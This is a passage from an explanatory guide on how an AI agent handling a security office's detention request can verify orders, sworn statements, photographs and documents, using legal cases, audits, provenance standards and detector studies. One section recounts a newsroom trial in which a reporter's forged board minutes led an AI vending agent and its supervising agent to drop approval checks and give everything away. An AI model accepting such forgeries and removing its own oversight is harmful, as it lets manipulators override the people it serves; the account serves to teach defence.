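The provider's copy leaves out the case summary and the grounds for considering the order necessary and proportionate. According to the SIRIUS project's *Background note to the SIRIUS Guidelines* (2026), those go only to the authority in the provider's own country, and only when the rules require notifying it. In an emergency, the provider receives the reasons for the urgency but has eight hours to comply instead of ten days.

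The provider can object that the certificate is incomplete or plainly mistaken, that it doesn't hold the data, or that the order conflicts with legal privilege or press freedom. If the case reaches enforcement, it can also object that no competent authority issued or validated the order. It has no right to refuse on the ground that the police have the facts wrong. Only the authority in the provider's country can refuse an order because it would clearly violate fundamental rights. In an emergency, that authority has 96 hours to object, so the provider may have handed over the data days earlier. Countries must be able to fine providers up to 2% of their worldwide turnover for failing to comply.

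The preamble bases this arrangement on "mutual trust" between member states and makes the issuing authority responsible for the order's legality. This is reasonable if an independent judge has read the file, because that judge is in a better position to assess the case than a company lawyer who has only a form. No judge has signed the request about R.M., so an agent that deferred to the office as a provider defers to a European court would do so without that safeguard. The agent should find out whether local law requires a judge's approval and, if so, ask for it.

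The European system was also incomplete on the day the Regulation took effect. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported that day that the shared computer system was not yet operational and that many countries had not finished their own legislation. Houthoff, a Dutch law firm, understood the Commission's guidance to mean that authorities could not yet formally send orders. HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today* relays a different reading, that authorities can send orders by other means if both countries have passed their laws. The Regulation allows other means when the system is unavailable, as long as the recipient can establish that the order is authentic. By 25 September authorities had begun issuing requests, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026).

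The rule requiring qualified signatures covers documents sent through the shared system, so a genuine order sent by email may not have a qualified signature. HaystackID advises providers to treat an emailed certificate with the same suspicion as any other unauthenticated demand. Until the system is running everywhere, a forger can send a provider an unfamiliar form with an eight-hour deadline and the threat of a large fine.

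## Sworn statements and the files behind them

Even if the security office did send the package, the case against R.M. still consists of claims by an unnamed analyst citing an unnamed source. The agent can ask the office for a sworn statement instead. A sworn statement is one kind of attestation, a statement that an identifiable person or device vouches for by oath or digital signature.

A sworn statement has a named author, whom a court can question later. The author normally has to explain how they know what they claim, and faces a penalty for lying. That explanation is often the most useful part of the statement. Under oath, a careful analyst might replace "a reliable source" with "Sergeant K. told me that an informant, whom I have never met, described R.M. as 'angry enough to do something'." The agent needs this detail because it makes the case look much weaker.

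An oath covers what the author believes, and that belief may be false. The affidavit that US police swear to when they apply for a warrant can rely on hearsay and tips. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court said that such an affidavit is "truthful" if the officer believes the information or appropriately accepts it as true. An analyst who sincerely misunderstood the informant can therefore swear to the attack plan without committing perjury.

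### When a penalty deters lying

A penalty deters a calculating liar if the chance of incurring it, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from the lie. Suppose lying about R.M. is worth 10 units to the analyst and the penalty for perjury is 100 units. The analyst will tell the truth if the chance of punishment is above 10%.

But the analyst is punished only if several things all happen. Say there is a 30% chance that someone discovers the statement is false, a 50% chance that they can then show the analyst knew, a 20% chance that a prosecutor then brings charges, and a 70% chance that a court then convicts. The chance of punishment is about 2%, so the expected penalty is about 2 and the lie is worth telling. To deter it, the penalty would have to be nearly five times as severe.

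These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a low chance of punishment. Prosecutors depend on the police officers they would have to charge. In *Franks*, the court thought that perjury prosecutions, internal discipline and lawsuits were unlikely to be enough to deter false affidavits, and it quoted an earlier opinion that mocked the idea that a district attorney would prosecute "himself or his associates". Lies about future attacks are also hard to expose. If R.M. spends 14 days in a cell and nothing happens, the office can say that the detention worked. And if the head of the office wants a rival locked up until after an election, the gain may be far more than 10.

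Oaths also do little about honest mistakes. In the earlier example, 50 of the office's 1,000 reports of attack plans were true. If 200 of the other 950 were lies and 750 were mistakes, an oath that deterred every liar and changed nothing else would leave 800 reports, 50 of them true, and the base rate would rise from 5% to just over 6%. An oath could help more if it made honest analysts go back and check. Some evidently don't check enough, since the US government had to correct a sworn declaration it had used to defend sending troops to Portland.

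### Challenging an affidavit after the search

In March 1976, two detectives in Dover, Delaware, applied for a warrant to search the apartment of Jerome Franks, whom they suspected of rape. The victim had described her attacker's clothes. The detectives swore that they had spoken personally with two men at the youth centre where Franks worked, who said he often wore similar clothes. They got the warrant and found matching clothes and a knife.

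Franks's lawyer wanted to call both men as witnesses. He said they would testify that the detectives had never interviewed them, and that anything they had told another officer was "somewhat different" from the affidavit. The Delaware courts refused to hear this evidence, holding that a defendant could never challenge the truth of an affidavit behind a warrant.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that defendants are entitled to a hearing if they identify a specific false statement, allege that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and offer evidence such as witnesses' sworn statements. The judge then sets the disputed statement aside and asks whether the rest of the affidavit would still justify the search. If it would, there is no hearing. The agent used the same crossing-out test to find which claims each measure depends on. At the hearing, the defendant has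 to show that the officer more likely than not lied or was reckless. If the defendant succeeds and the rest of the affidavit is insufficient, the court voids the warrant and excludes what the police found. The justices left it to Delaware to decide whether Franks had offered enough evidence for a hearing.

The rule does not cover careless errors, or lies by a private informant whom the officer believed. An officer who honestly looked up the wrong R.M. would be safe from challenge.

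The challenge comes after the search because a suspect who knew about the application could destroy the evidence. The judge who issues the warrant therefore hears only from the police, often in a hurry, and has no access to information that might contradict them. This reasoning applies less well to detention. The office may need to surprise R.M. to make the arrest, but secrecy matters much less once R.M. is in custody. A judge could hear R.M.'s side the next morning, and the agent could write that requirement into the draft order.

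Later challenges correct few warrants. A 1983 study of 7,500 cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania found that defendants tried to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. If the police search a home and find nothing, the person who lives there usually has no trial at which to challenge the search. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the judge who reads the affidavit before the search.

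### Three minutes in Utah

Police in Utah apply for warrants through an online system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The study is the largest quantitative analysis of warrants to date, according to *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), an article in UConn Today, which de Figueiredo's university publishes.

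Judges approved 93% of applications at first submission and 98% eventually. Counting applications that officers withdrew before a decision lowers these rates to 90% and 97%. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve an application and almost 7 minutes to deny one, so they seem to have expected to approve and slowed down only when something looked wrong.

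Judges did not spend noticeably longer reviewing longer affidavits. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.07, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit was nearly 2,700 words long, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it, whereas adults typically read about 240. After comparing review times with plausible reading speeds, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved.

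In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the study, as KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reported. The judiciary said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data and problems with the methods almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. Its own data showed an average review of about 12 minutes. In the statement KSL quoted, the judiciary did not say what the inaccuracies were.

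The 12-minute average is consistent with the three-minute median. If three reviews take 2, 3 and 31 minutes, the median is 3 and the mean is 12. The study's own mean was almost 23 minutes, or about 9 after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. Earlier Utah data show the same pattern. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported an average of about eight minutes, although judges had approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three.

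A software fault would be a more serious problem for the study. Some judges said the system had logged them out in the middle of a review, which could have restarted the clock and made reviews look shorter than they were. The researchers found no sign of this but admitted that their data probably wouldn't show it. Still, a study that did not use the software had similar results. In 1985 Van Duizend and colleagues reported that the 84 warrant proceedings they had observed in person lasted a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

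A high approval rate could mean that judges approve almost anything or that police rarely submit weak applications. The researchers could not measure how many applications deserved approval. Judges did not all apply the same standard, because some approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%. Several officers said they waited to submit applications until a more favourable judge was on duty. An office could similarly seek out a more favourable AI system.

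A slower reading would have caught some errors. One judge spent 39 seconds approving a phone search on an application that listed "a rose gold iPhone" as the premises, and issued a warrant that did not identify whose phone it was. But the judge in Dover could not have learned from the affidavit alone whether the detectives had really spoken with the two men. Someone had to check the detectives' notes or ask the witnesses.

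### A document for every fact

When the FBI wants to wiretap or secretly search someone in a national security case, it applies to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The court hears only from the government, and the target generally gets no later chance to contest the order. In 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications, and in 2001 the FBI adopted the Woods Procedures for checking the factual claims in its applications.

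The agent on the case has to compile a "Woods File" containing a document for every factual statement in the application, and each should be the most authoritative available. If the application describes an informant's reliability, the agent must get the description approved by someone such as the informant's handling officer. The agent then signs a form stating that each fact is accurate and supported, and a supervisor reviews the file and signs too. To renew the surveillance, the agent has to verify the old facts again.

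To test how well this worked, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General selected 29 applications from eight FBI offices to check against their files, as its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes. The FBI could not find four of the original files, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. In March 2020 the auditors reported apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 applications whose files they could check.

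The FBI and the Justice Department then did their own review of the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court. They judged four of these material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision. In another 209 instances, the file lacked adequate support that the FBI later found elsewhere. Together, these make more than 400 instances of non-compliance. The FBI also checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, and the auditors found that at least 183 of the files, including the four from their sample, had been missing or incomplete. The auditors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the error rate in them may not be typical.

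In one of the material errors, the application said the target had expressed support for an organisation but left out the FBI's own evidence that the target had done so to provoke a reaction from law enforcement.

Officials replied that most of the errors were trivial. The FBI said that the non-material ones included misspellings and slightly wrong dates, and emphasised that no error had undermined the court's decisions. In the first 14 applications it reviewed, the FBI had flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements, or 2.4%, and judged one of the 64 material. This isn't obviously a bad rate for paperwork that busy agents assemble by hand, but each application contained about 190 factual statements. If each statement had an independent 2.4% chance of being wrong, only about 1% of applications would contain no errors.

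The auditors objected that 124 of the 201 non-material errors known at the time were not typing mistakes or wrong dates. One application said the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the file showed a return from a different continent. The Justice Department, which was judging its own applications, classed this error as non-material. The auditors took no position on which errors mattered. In 34 earlier internal reviews, the FBI and the department had found about 390 problems and classed none as material.

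The auditors generally found only a signature to show that a supervisor had reviewed a file, and they could not tell whether the supervisor had opened the documents. They recommended that the FBI consider having someone independent of the investigation verify the file, because people who already believe a case are likely to see support that isn't there. The FBI's account of its missing files was also misleading, because it told the court that it had accounted for every file without disclosing how many its offices had just rebuilt. A rebuilt file may support the application, but it can't show that anyone checked the facts before submitting the application.

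### What the file check missed about Carter Page

The watchdog started this audit because of an earlier case. From autumn 2016, the FBI had court approval to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, in its inquiry into Russian interference in the election. In 2019 the watchdog found that four applications contained 17 significant errors and omissions, which made the case for surveillance look stronger than it was, according to a USA Today article in the Department of Justice's *OIG Woods Audit Media Coverage* (2021).

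Agents would have caught some of these problems if they had followed the Woods Procedures. The applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and overstated how much of his earlier information the FBI had corroborated. The agents never obtained approval for this description from Steele's FBI handler, who later told the watchdog that he would have refused it.

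Other problems would have remained even if the file had been complete. Steele's main source told the FBI in interviews that Steele's reporting was wrong on several critical points, but the FBI kept relying on the reports when it renewed the surveillance. The statement "Steele reported X" matches a file containing Steele's report of X, whether or not X is true. The procedure requires a document for each statement in the application, but it doesn't require the agent to include facts that would weaken the application. It also doesn't reveal when two documents in the file go back to the same source, as happened in the Page applications.

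Comparing an application with its file also fails if someone has altered the file. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2020 to falsifying a document used in an application to monitor Carter Page.

The 2019 investigation found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to open the inquiry. The later audit gives further reason to doubt political bias, since it found similar carelessness in cases unrelated to Trump. Agents who want to finish an application can leave out inconvenient facts without any plan to deceive.

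The Justice Department has since tried to address omissions. In May 2020 its lawyers began auditing a sample of applications for completeness as well as accuracy, and officials said these audits were slow but already useful. The department also stopped telling the FBI in advance which applications would get its regular accuracy reviews. In July 2021 the FBI made field agents, rather than headquarters managers, the main people who swear to applications. The managers had typically lacked detailed knowledge of the cases.

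### An attestation form for the agent

An AI system could require a form that combines the oath with the file and asks about omissions. The table shows one possible version.

| What the author must provide | What the AI can check | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name, post and authority to make the request | The digital signature and an official register | That the author isn't signing under pressure |
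| Each claim the measure depends on, on its own line | Whether the measure would be justified without it | Nothing further at this step |
| How the author knows, with the source's exact words | Whether the claim follows from those words | That the source said them and was right |
| The best document for each claim, unedited | Whether names, dates, quotations and meaning match | That the document is genuine |
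| The source's record, confirmed by the source's handler | Whether the handler confirms it when asked | That the handler is honest |
| All known evidence against the claim | The other exhibits and public records, and the case file if it has access | That nobody has hidden or failed to record evidence |
| Any earlier refusal of the same request | Its own logs, if it keeps them | What other officials and AI systems decided |
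| The name of a reviewer outside the investigation, and which documents they opened | Access logs, if it works inside the agency | That the reviewer read carefully |

The AI is probably best at comparing claims with documents. It can go through 190 statements without losing focus, and it should notice when the application and the file give different continents. It can also record which passage it relied on for each statement, so that a person can check its work in a way that a supervisor's signature alone doesn't allow.

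The line about contrary evidence turns many omissions into false statements. An analyst who knows about R.M.'s swimming pool business has to disclose it or falsely swear that there is nothing to disclose. This makes omitting it riskier for the analyst and easier for a court to punish if the business is discovered. The line doesn't help if the analyst never looked into what R.M. does for a living, so the analyst should also have to state on the form where they searched.

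If the completed form shows that the informant reported only anger, the agent can ask the informant's handler what else the informant said.

In an emergency, the office may not have time for all of this. The agent could accept just a name, the source's exact words and any known contrary evidence, which a duty officer can write down in a few minutes. In return, it could draft an order that expires after 24 hours unless the office completes the form and a judge approves a longer detention.

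## Checking photographs, video and documents

Even if the office completes the form, the agent has to trust that its two exhibits, the photograph of the burning car and the memo about R.M., are genuine.

The agent needs to check whether each exhibit has been altered or invented, whether it shows what the caption says, and whether that supports the claim. A photograph can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a genuine, correctly captioned photograph of a car burning in the central square tonight doesn't support a claim of rioting if an electrical fault caused the fire.

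### An old video of a burning police car

On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, a video of a burning police car spread on X. One post said, "LA is burning." The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and Senator Ted Cruz both shared the footage, according to CBS News' *Fake videos and conspiracies fuel falsehoods about Los Angeles protests*. But a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture online, showed that the local station KNBC had uploaded it on 30 May 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. Tuquero (2025) reported this in *A video of a burning police car in Los Angeles* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

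Only the caption was false, so checking the video for signs of editing would not have helped. The claim that the 2025 protests included violence was partly true. Some protesters threw rocks at highway patrol vehicles, and on the day the video spread, people set fire to five driverless taxis. The old footage made such fires look more common than they were. An agent that recognised the video should disregard it, but should not conclude that the protest was peaceful.

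False captions seem to be more common than fake images or videos. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted about 150,000 cases in which X users wrote notes disputing a post with an image or video. About 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were real but miscaptioned, while 16% of the images and 13% of the videos were AI-generated. The sorting was mostly automatic but matched manual checks about 90% of the time. Exhibits from a security office may differ from posts on X, and the number of AI-generated fakes is rising. Still, a search for earlier copies takes seconds, so the agent should do it early.

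The search finds only pictures that someone has put online. If the office attached an unpublished photograph of a riot that happened three years ago, the agent would find nothing and would have to study the scene in the photograph. Scaffolding, shop signs or bare trees might not match how the square looks this week.

### How content credentials work

A camera can attach a provenance record to a photograph, which makes some of this investigation unnecessary. Provenance means where an exhibit came from and what has happened to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials.

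Suppose a police officer photographs the burning car with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash of the picture and puts it in a manifest, a set of statements about the picture that can include the time, place and camera model. It then signs the manifest with its private key, much as the office signed its package.

Later, a colleague crops the picture in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program checks the camera's manifest, adds a second one that records the crop, and signs that too. When the agent receives the file, its software confirms that nothing has changed since the last signature and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

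A cropped picture's file usually leaves out the uncropped original, so the agent can't repeat the check on the original and has to rely on the editing program's record that it was valid, as the C2PA explainer describes. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the C2PA standard and then saves it in one that does, the history may not show the crop, and whoever signs the new version implicitly vouches for the crop.

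A valid credential is much better evidence than the date cameras normally store in a file, since anyone can edit that date. But it doesn't show that a picture is true or that its caption is accurate. Many cameras will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake picture. A timestamp from an outside service shows only that the picture existed by that time, and the picture could be much older.

The edit history can also make a genuine picture look fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes an attacker who takes a real photograph and makes a trivial change with an AI tool. The tool accurately records that it edited the picture, and a crude checker then labels the whole image as AI-generated. A security office could use this trick to discredit a bystander's photograph of a peaceful crowd. The agent should therefore check which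 part of the picture the AI changed, if the manifest records it.

### The Nikon that signed a picture of a pug

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Nikon said the feature let users prove that a photo was taken with one of its cameras. Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack got a Z6III to sign a picture it had not taken.

Horshack had two Z6III cameras and had turned on signing in only one, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). With the other, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the signing camera and chose that picture as the first half of a multiple exposure, a mode that combines two shots in one image. He took the second shot with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the result was the first picture with a valid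 signature, and it passed an online verification tool.

Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane, which he had converted into Nikon's raw file format. The camera signed an exact digital copy of it. He did this without breaking the cryptography, because the camera signed whatever its multiple exposure mode produced, and Nikon had not stopped that mode from accepting unsigned pictures.

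Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The available verification tools also didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug. When Horshack made a tool check for revocation, the picture failed verification. The revocation also invalidated the credentials on photographers' genuine pictures. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, the service was still disabled, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

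An agent that receives a signed photograph should therefore turn on the revocation check and search for known flaws in the camera model. Young and colleagues think the problem goes beyond Nikon, and conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance because the signing happens on a device that an attacker may own and can tamper with. Recent phones are better protected, and newer versions of the standard give certificates a security level that the agent can look up. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its doubts are more persuasive than a competitor's would be. Its researchers also expect that governments with advanced capabilities will be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and the other technical methods they studied, which matters in our case because the requester is a government office.

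### Why a missing credential proves little

Most genuine photographs have no credential. Many cameras can't create one, using the feature is optional, and a screenshot or a social media upload can remove it. In its explainer, C2PA says "Maybe" to whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file by their absence alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3% of genuine protest photographs and 1% of fabricated ones have a credential. Then 97% of the genuine ones and 99% of the fabricated ones lack it, so the likelihood ratio of a missing credential (genuine to fabricated) is about 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. If the agent treated a missing credential as a sign of fraud, it would mostly reject pictures from bystanders with older phones, who may be the only people contradicting the office.

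A missing credential matters more if there should have been one. If the office says the picture came from a police camera that signs everything, the agent should ask for the original file, and for an explanation if that file is unsigned too. Credentials may become more common, because a California law will require makers of cameras and phones produced for sale there from 2028 to offer users the option of recording provenance.

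### Watermarks and the fake Maduro photographs

A watermark is harder to remove by accident, because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID makes invisible changes to the images that Google's AI tools generate. A detector can recognise the pattern, often even after someone has edited the image.

On 3 January 2026 President Trump announced that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A picture soon circulated of Maduro between two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents, with a small aircraft behind them. The most common version looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes AI generation harder to detect. Fact-checkers at the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found a clearer copy, and SynthID detected Google's watermark for AI-generated images in small areas of it. The EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*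 suggests that a date stamp and a grainy effect might have weakened the signal. In a set of sharper pictures of Maduro on an airfield, SynthID found the watermark across large areas.

Comparison with real photographs also suggested that the images were fake. In the official picture Trump released, Maduro wore a grey tracksuit that didn't match the clothes in the fakes. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, reported that someone had made another widely shared image without an image generator, by putting Maduro's head on a 2022 photograph of a Ukrainian politician's arrest.

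Yet US forces really had captured Maduro. A fake exhibit can accompany a true claim, so the agent should set the picture aside and look for other evidence. It should also ask where the office got the picture. The office was careless if it found the picture online, but if someone there made it, the agent should be much more suspicious of everything else in the package.

A SynthID match is strong evidence that a Google tool made or edited the image, though the edit may have been minor. An image without a match could still come from another company's generator or from an open model that adds no watermark. Young and colleagues also cite research in which attackers removed watermarks with little loss of quality, and warn that an attacker can add a watermark to a genuine picture to make it look synthetic.

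### How often detectors are wrong

If a picture has no credential or watermark, the agent can use a detector, a model that looks for signs of AI generation in the picture itself. The most important measures of a detector are its sensitivity, which is the share of fakes it catches, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of real pictures it wrongly flags.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on about 21,700 images from disputed posts on X between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated and half were real pictures with misleading captions. The first three systems in the table are specialised detectors, and the others are general AI models that can interpret images.

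| System | AI-generated images caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41% | 25% |
| RINE | 53% | 31% |
| BFree | 53% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% |

All six caught a smaller share of newer fakes. RINE's sensitivity fell from 75% in early 2023 to 39% in late 2025, and Gemma's fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms stayed about the same, so the most likely explanation is that the fakes got better. The most capable current models might do better than these six, but they would also face images from newer generators.

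The drop can be even larger for video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine detectors on silent five-second clips of a person speaking, some real and some made with seven recent generators. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 94% on an older set of videos and 50% on the new ones. The best detector scored 70% on the new clips. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, it missed 36% of the fakes and flagged 36% of the real clips. People who watched the clips recognised 53% of the fakes and 76% of the real ones.

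All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so this was a hard test for them. The results show that an out-of-date detector can be useless, but one trained on the newest generators might do much better. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their own detector could reach about 95% accuracy if the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool the detector. They describe this estimate as speculation, and a dishonest office would try to fool the detector.

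Commercial detectors seem to be better on the whole. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems on 100 deliberately difficult images, and the typical commercial product beat both the typical general AI model and the typical free detector. But only 21 of the images were real, so one mistake on a real image changes a system's false alarm rate by almost five percentage points. An accuracy figure also means little by itself, since a program that labelled every image in this test fake would be right 79% of the time. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024, according to a benchmark that *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites.

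A dishonest office can also run its pictures through a public detector and send only one that passes. Young and colleagues recommend restricting access to detectors and hiding their confidence scores to make this trial and error harder.

Forgery detectors that look for traces of editing in a scanned document, such as a name in a slightly different font, have a further weakness. They might catch a memo in which someone had replaced another person's name with R.M.'s, but if the analyst typed a false memo from scratch, there would be no edit to find. Detecting that a language model wrote the memo wouldn't help much either, because honest offices use language models too. The agent has to compare what the memo says with other records.

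### The letters from Niger

This method exposed a forgery shortly before the invasion of Iraq. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, copies of letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. US officials had received copies in October 2002, and a State Department analyst had already found them suspicious.

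The IAEA compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. A letter dated October 2000 bore the signature of Allele Habibou as foreign minister, but he had left that post in 1989. Another, supposedly from the president, cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the specific allegations based on them were unfounded.

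The inspectors could check the letters without analysing the ink or paper, because the letters named officials, dates and laws, and the forger had no control over the records of who had been foreign minister in 2000. The memo about R.M. gives the agent much less to check, because its analyst and source are both unnamed. The agent should ask for a case number, the date of the informant's report and the name of the officer who took it. An honest office can supply these easily, but a forger has to invent them, and the invented details may contradict other records.

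A better-informed forger would have used the right minister's name, and the security office could easily get its own staff and case numbers right.

### Forged minutes at a vending machine

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had set up the trial to see how such an agent would fail. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel. After a week of giveaways, the companies moved it to a better model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive.

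Katherine Long, a reporter, then sent Claudius a PDF that appeared to show the business was a Delaware company with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement". She added forged minutes in which a board made up of people in the chat suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free. Joanna Stern, who oversaw the trial for the Journal, called the document "obviously AI-generated" in an article republished by To Vima.

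The IAEA's method would have worked here. Claudius could have looked for the company in Delaware's public register, or asked Andon Labs whether the business had a board. Asking the supposed board members would have been less useful, since they were Long's colleagues and might have played along.

The forged minutes supported a false claim and also removed the agent whose job was to say no. The security office could try something similar by attaching a forged letter in which a minister waives the judge's approval. The agent should check a document like that more carefully than any other exhibit and confirm it directly with the minister's office.

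The trial is weak evidence of how today's models would perform. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first and on Sonnet 4.5 when the forgery worked. Both are old models, and whatever model Seymour used is at least a year old. Anthropic said that this version of Claudius had fewer guardrails than its public products, and that a long, crowded conversation might have made it lose track of its instructions. A newer model would probably be more suspicious of Long's PDF, but it would still have to ask someone else to find out whether the board existed.

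### Checking the photograph and the memo in order

The agent should start with the cheapest checks and with those that could make the rest unnecessary.

1. **Ask what the exhibit would prove if it were genuine.** No measure depends on the burned car alone, so if time is short, the agent can leave the photograph and look for live video. The memo deserves more time, because the detention order depends on it.
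2. **Ask for the original.** For the photograph, this means the file from the camera and the name of whoever took it. For the memo, it means the informant's report as the handler first wrote it down.
3. **Search for earlier copies.** A reverse image search may show that the car burned in another year. If the agent has access to the office's files, it can search for the memo's sentences and may find them in an old memo about someone else.
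4. **Compare the details with outside records.** The buildings in the photograph should match the square, and the fire service should have logged the fire. The laws the memo cites should exist, and its dates should fit together. If R.M. was abroad on the day of a supposed meeting, border or airline records may show it.
5. **Check for a credential and a watermark.** The agent should turn on the revocation check and treat a missing credential as almost no evidence. The memo may have a signature of its own. Its file may also have a creation date, which is easy to change but still worth comparing with the date on the page.
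6. **Run a detector on the photograph last.** If the detector flags the picture, the agent should go back to the office and ask more about where it came from. If not, the agent should not count that as confirmation.
7. **Write down what each exhibit supports.** After all this, the agent might record that the photograph is probably genuine and shows a car on fire in the square at about 21:10, but not who lit it or what the crowd is doing now. About the memo, it might record only that the office really sent it.

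## Comparing a claim with independent sources

The agent has to look for people and records that don't depend on the office, because studying the package further won't show whether the crowd is violent or whether R.M. is planning an attack.

### Who would know

The agent first lists who would know if the claim were true. If people are throwing stones in the square, the café owners, tram drivers, ambulance crews, reporters and protest organisers there have probably noticed. Writing the list before searching keeps the agent from settling for whatever a search engine ranks first, and the agent can later use the list to see whom it hasn't heard from.

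It should then prefer sources that have no stake in the answer, or that are speaking against their own interest. The organisers want people to think the protest is peaceful. Suppose they would admit to stone-throwing 30% of the time if it had happened, and 1% of the time if it hadn't. An admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30, while a denial has a ratio of about 0.7 and barely changes the odds. Likewise, the office's claim that the crowd is violent is weak evidence, but a report from one of its own patrols that the evening was quiet would be strong evidence.

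Next, the agent traces each report to its origin. It can look for phrases such as "police said", follow the links, and compare wording, pictures and mistakes. If five outlets misspell the same street name in the same way, they probably copied from one another or from one press release. Suppose the agent puts the chance of violence at 20%, and each independent news report has a likelihood ratio of 3. One report would raise the estimate to 43%, and four would raise it to 95%. But if four newspapers reprinted the office's press release, the estimate should stay at 20%, because the agent already had the office's account.

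The agent records contradictions as well as support. A search for "stones thrown central square" mostly finds reports that someone threw stones, so the agent should also search for accounts of a peaceful evening.

### How one informant became several sources

In circular reporting, one report seems to confirm another but derives from it. The Carter Page surveillance case includes an example. On 23 September 2016, Yahoo News published an article about US inquiries into Page's contacts with the Kremlin. The article cited "a well-placed Western intelligence source" for the claim that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians. The FBI already had reports of the same alleged meetings from Christopher Steele, the former British intelligence officer, so the article looked like a second source.

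But the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) reports that the article's author later confirmed Steele was the Western intelligence source. The research firm that had hired Steele had told him to brief reporters from five news organisations. If all five had published his claims, a web search would have found them in five well-known outlets that all relied on him. The article also mentioned intelligence that US officials had received about the meetings. That intelligence may have come from Steele too, because he had been giving the FBI his reports since July.

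The FBI saw part of the problem. Until 14 October, drafts of the first application named Steele as the article's source. In the final version, the FBI told the court that Steele's business associate, or the law firm that had hired the associate, had probably given Steele's findings to the press, and that it did not believe Steele had done so directly. Nobody could explain the change to the inspector general, who found no evidence that anyone had asked Steele. Asking might not have helped, since Steele told the inspector general that he didn't consider himself the source, because his briefing was off the record.

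The court could therefore have worked out that the article and the reports had a common origin. Stuart Evans, the Justice Department official who oversaw the application, said his office cited the article because parts of it, such as Page's denial, were favourable to him, and not as corroboration. If so, the false statement protected Steele's reputation more than it inflated the evidence. Evans had earlier asked whether Steele's decision to speak to the press suggested a bias.

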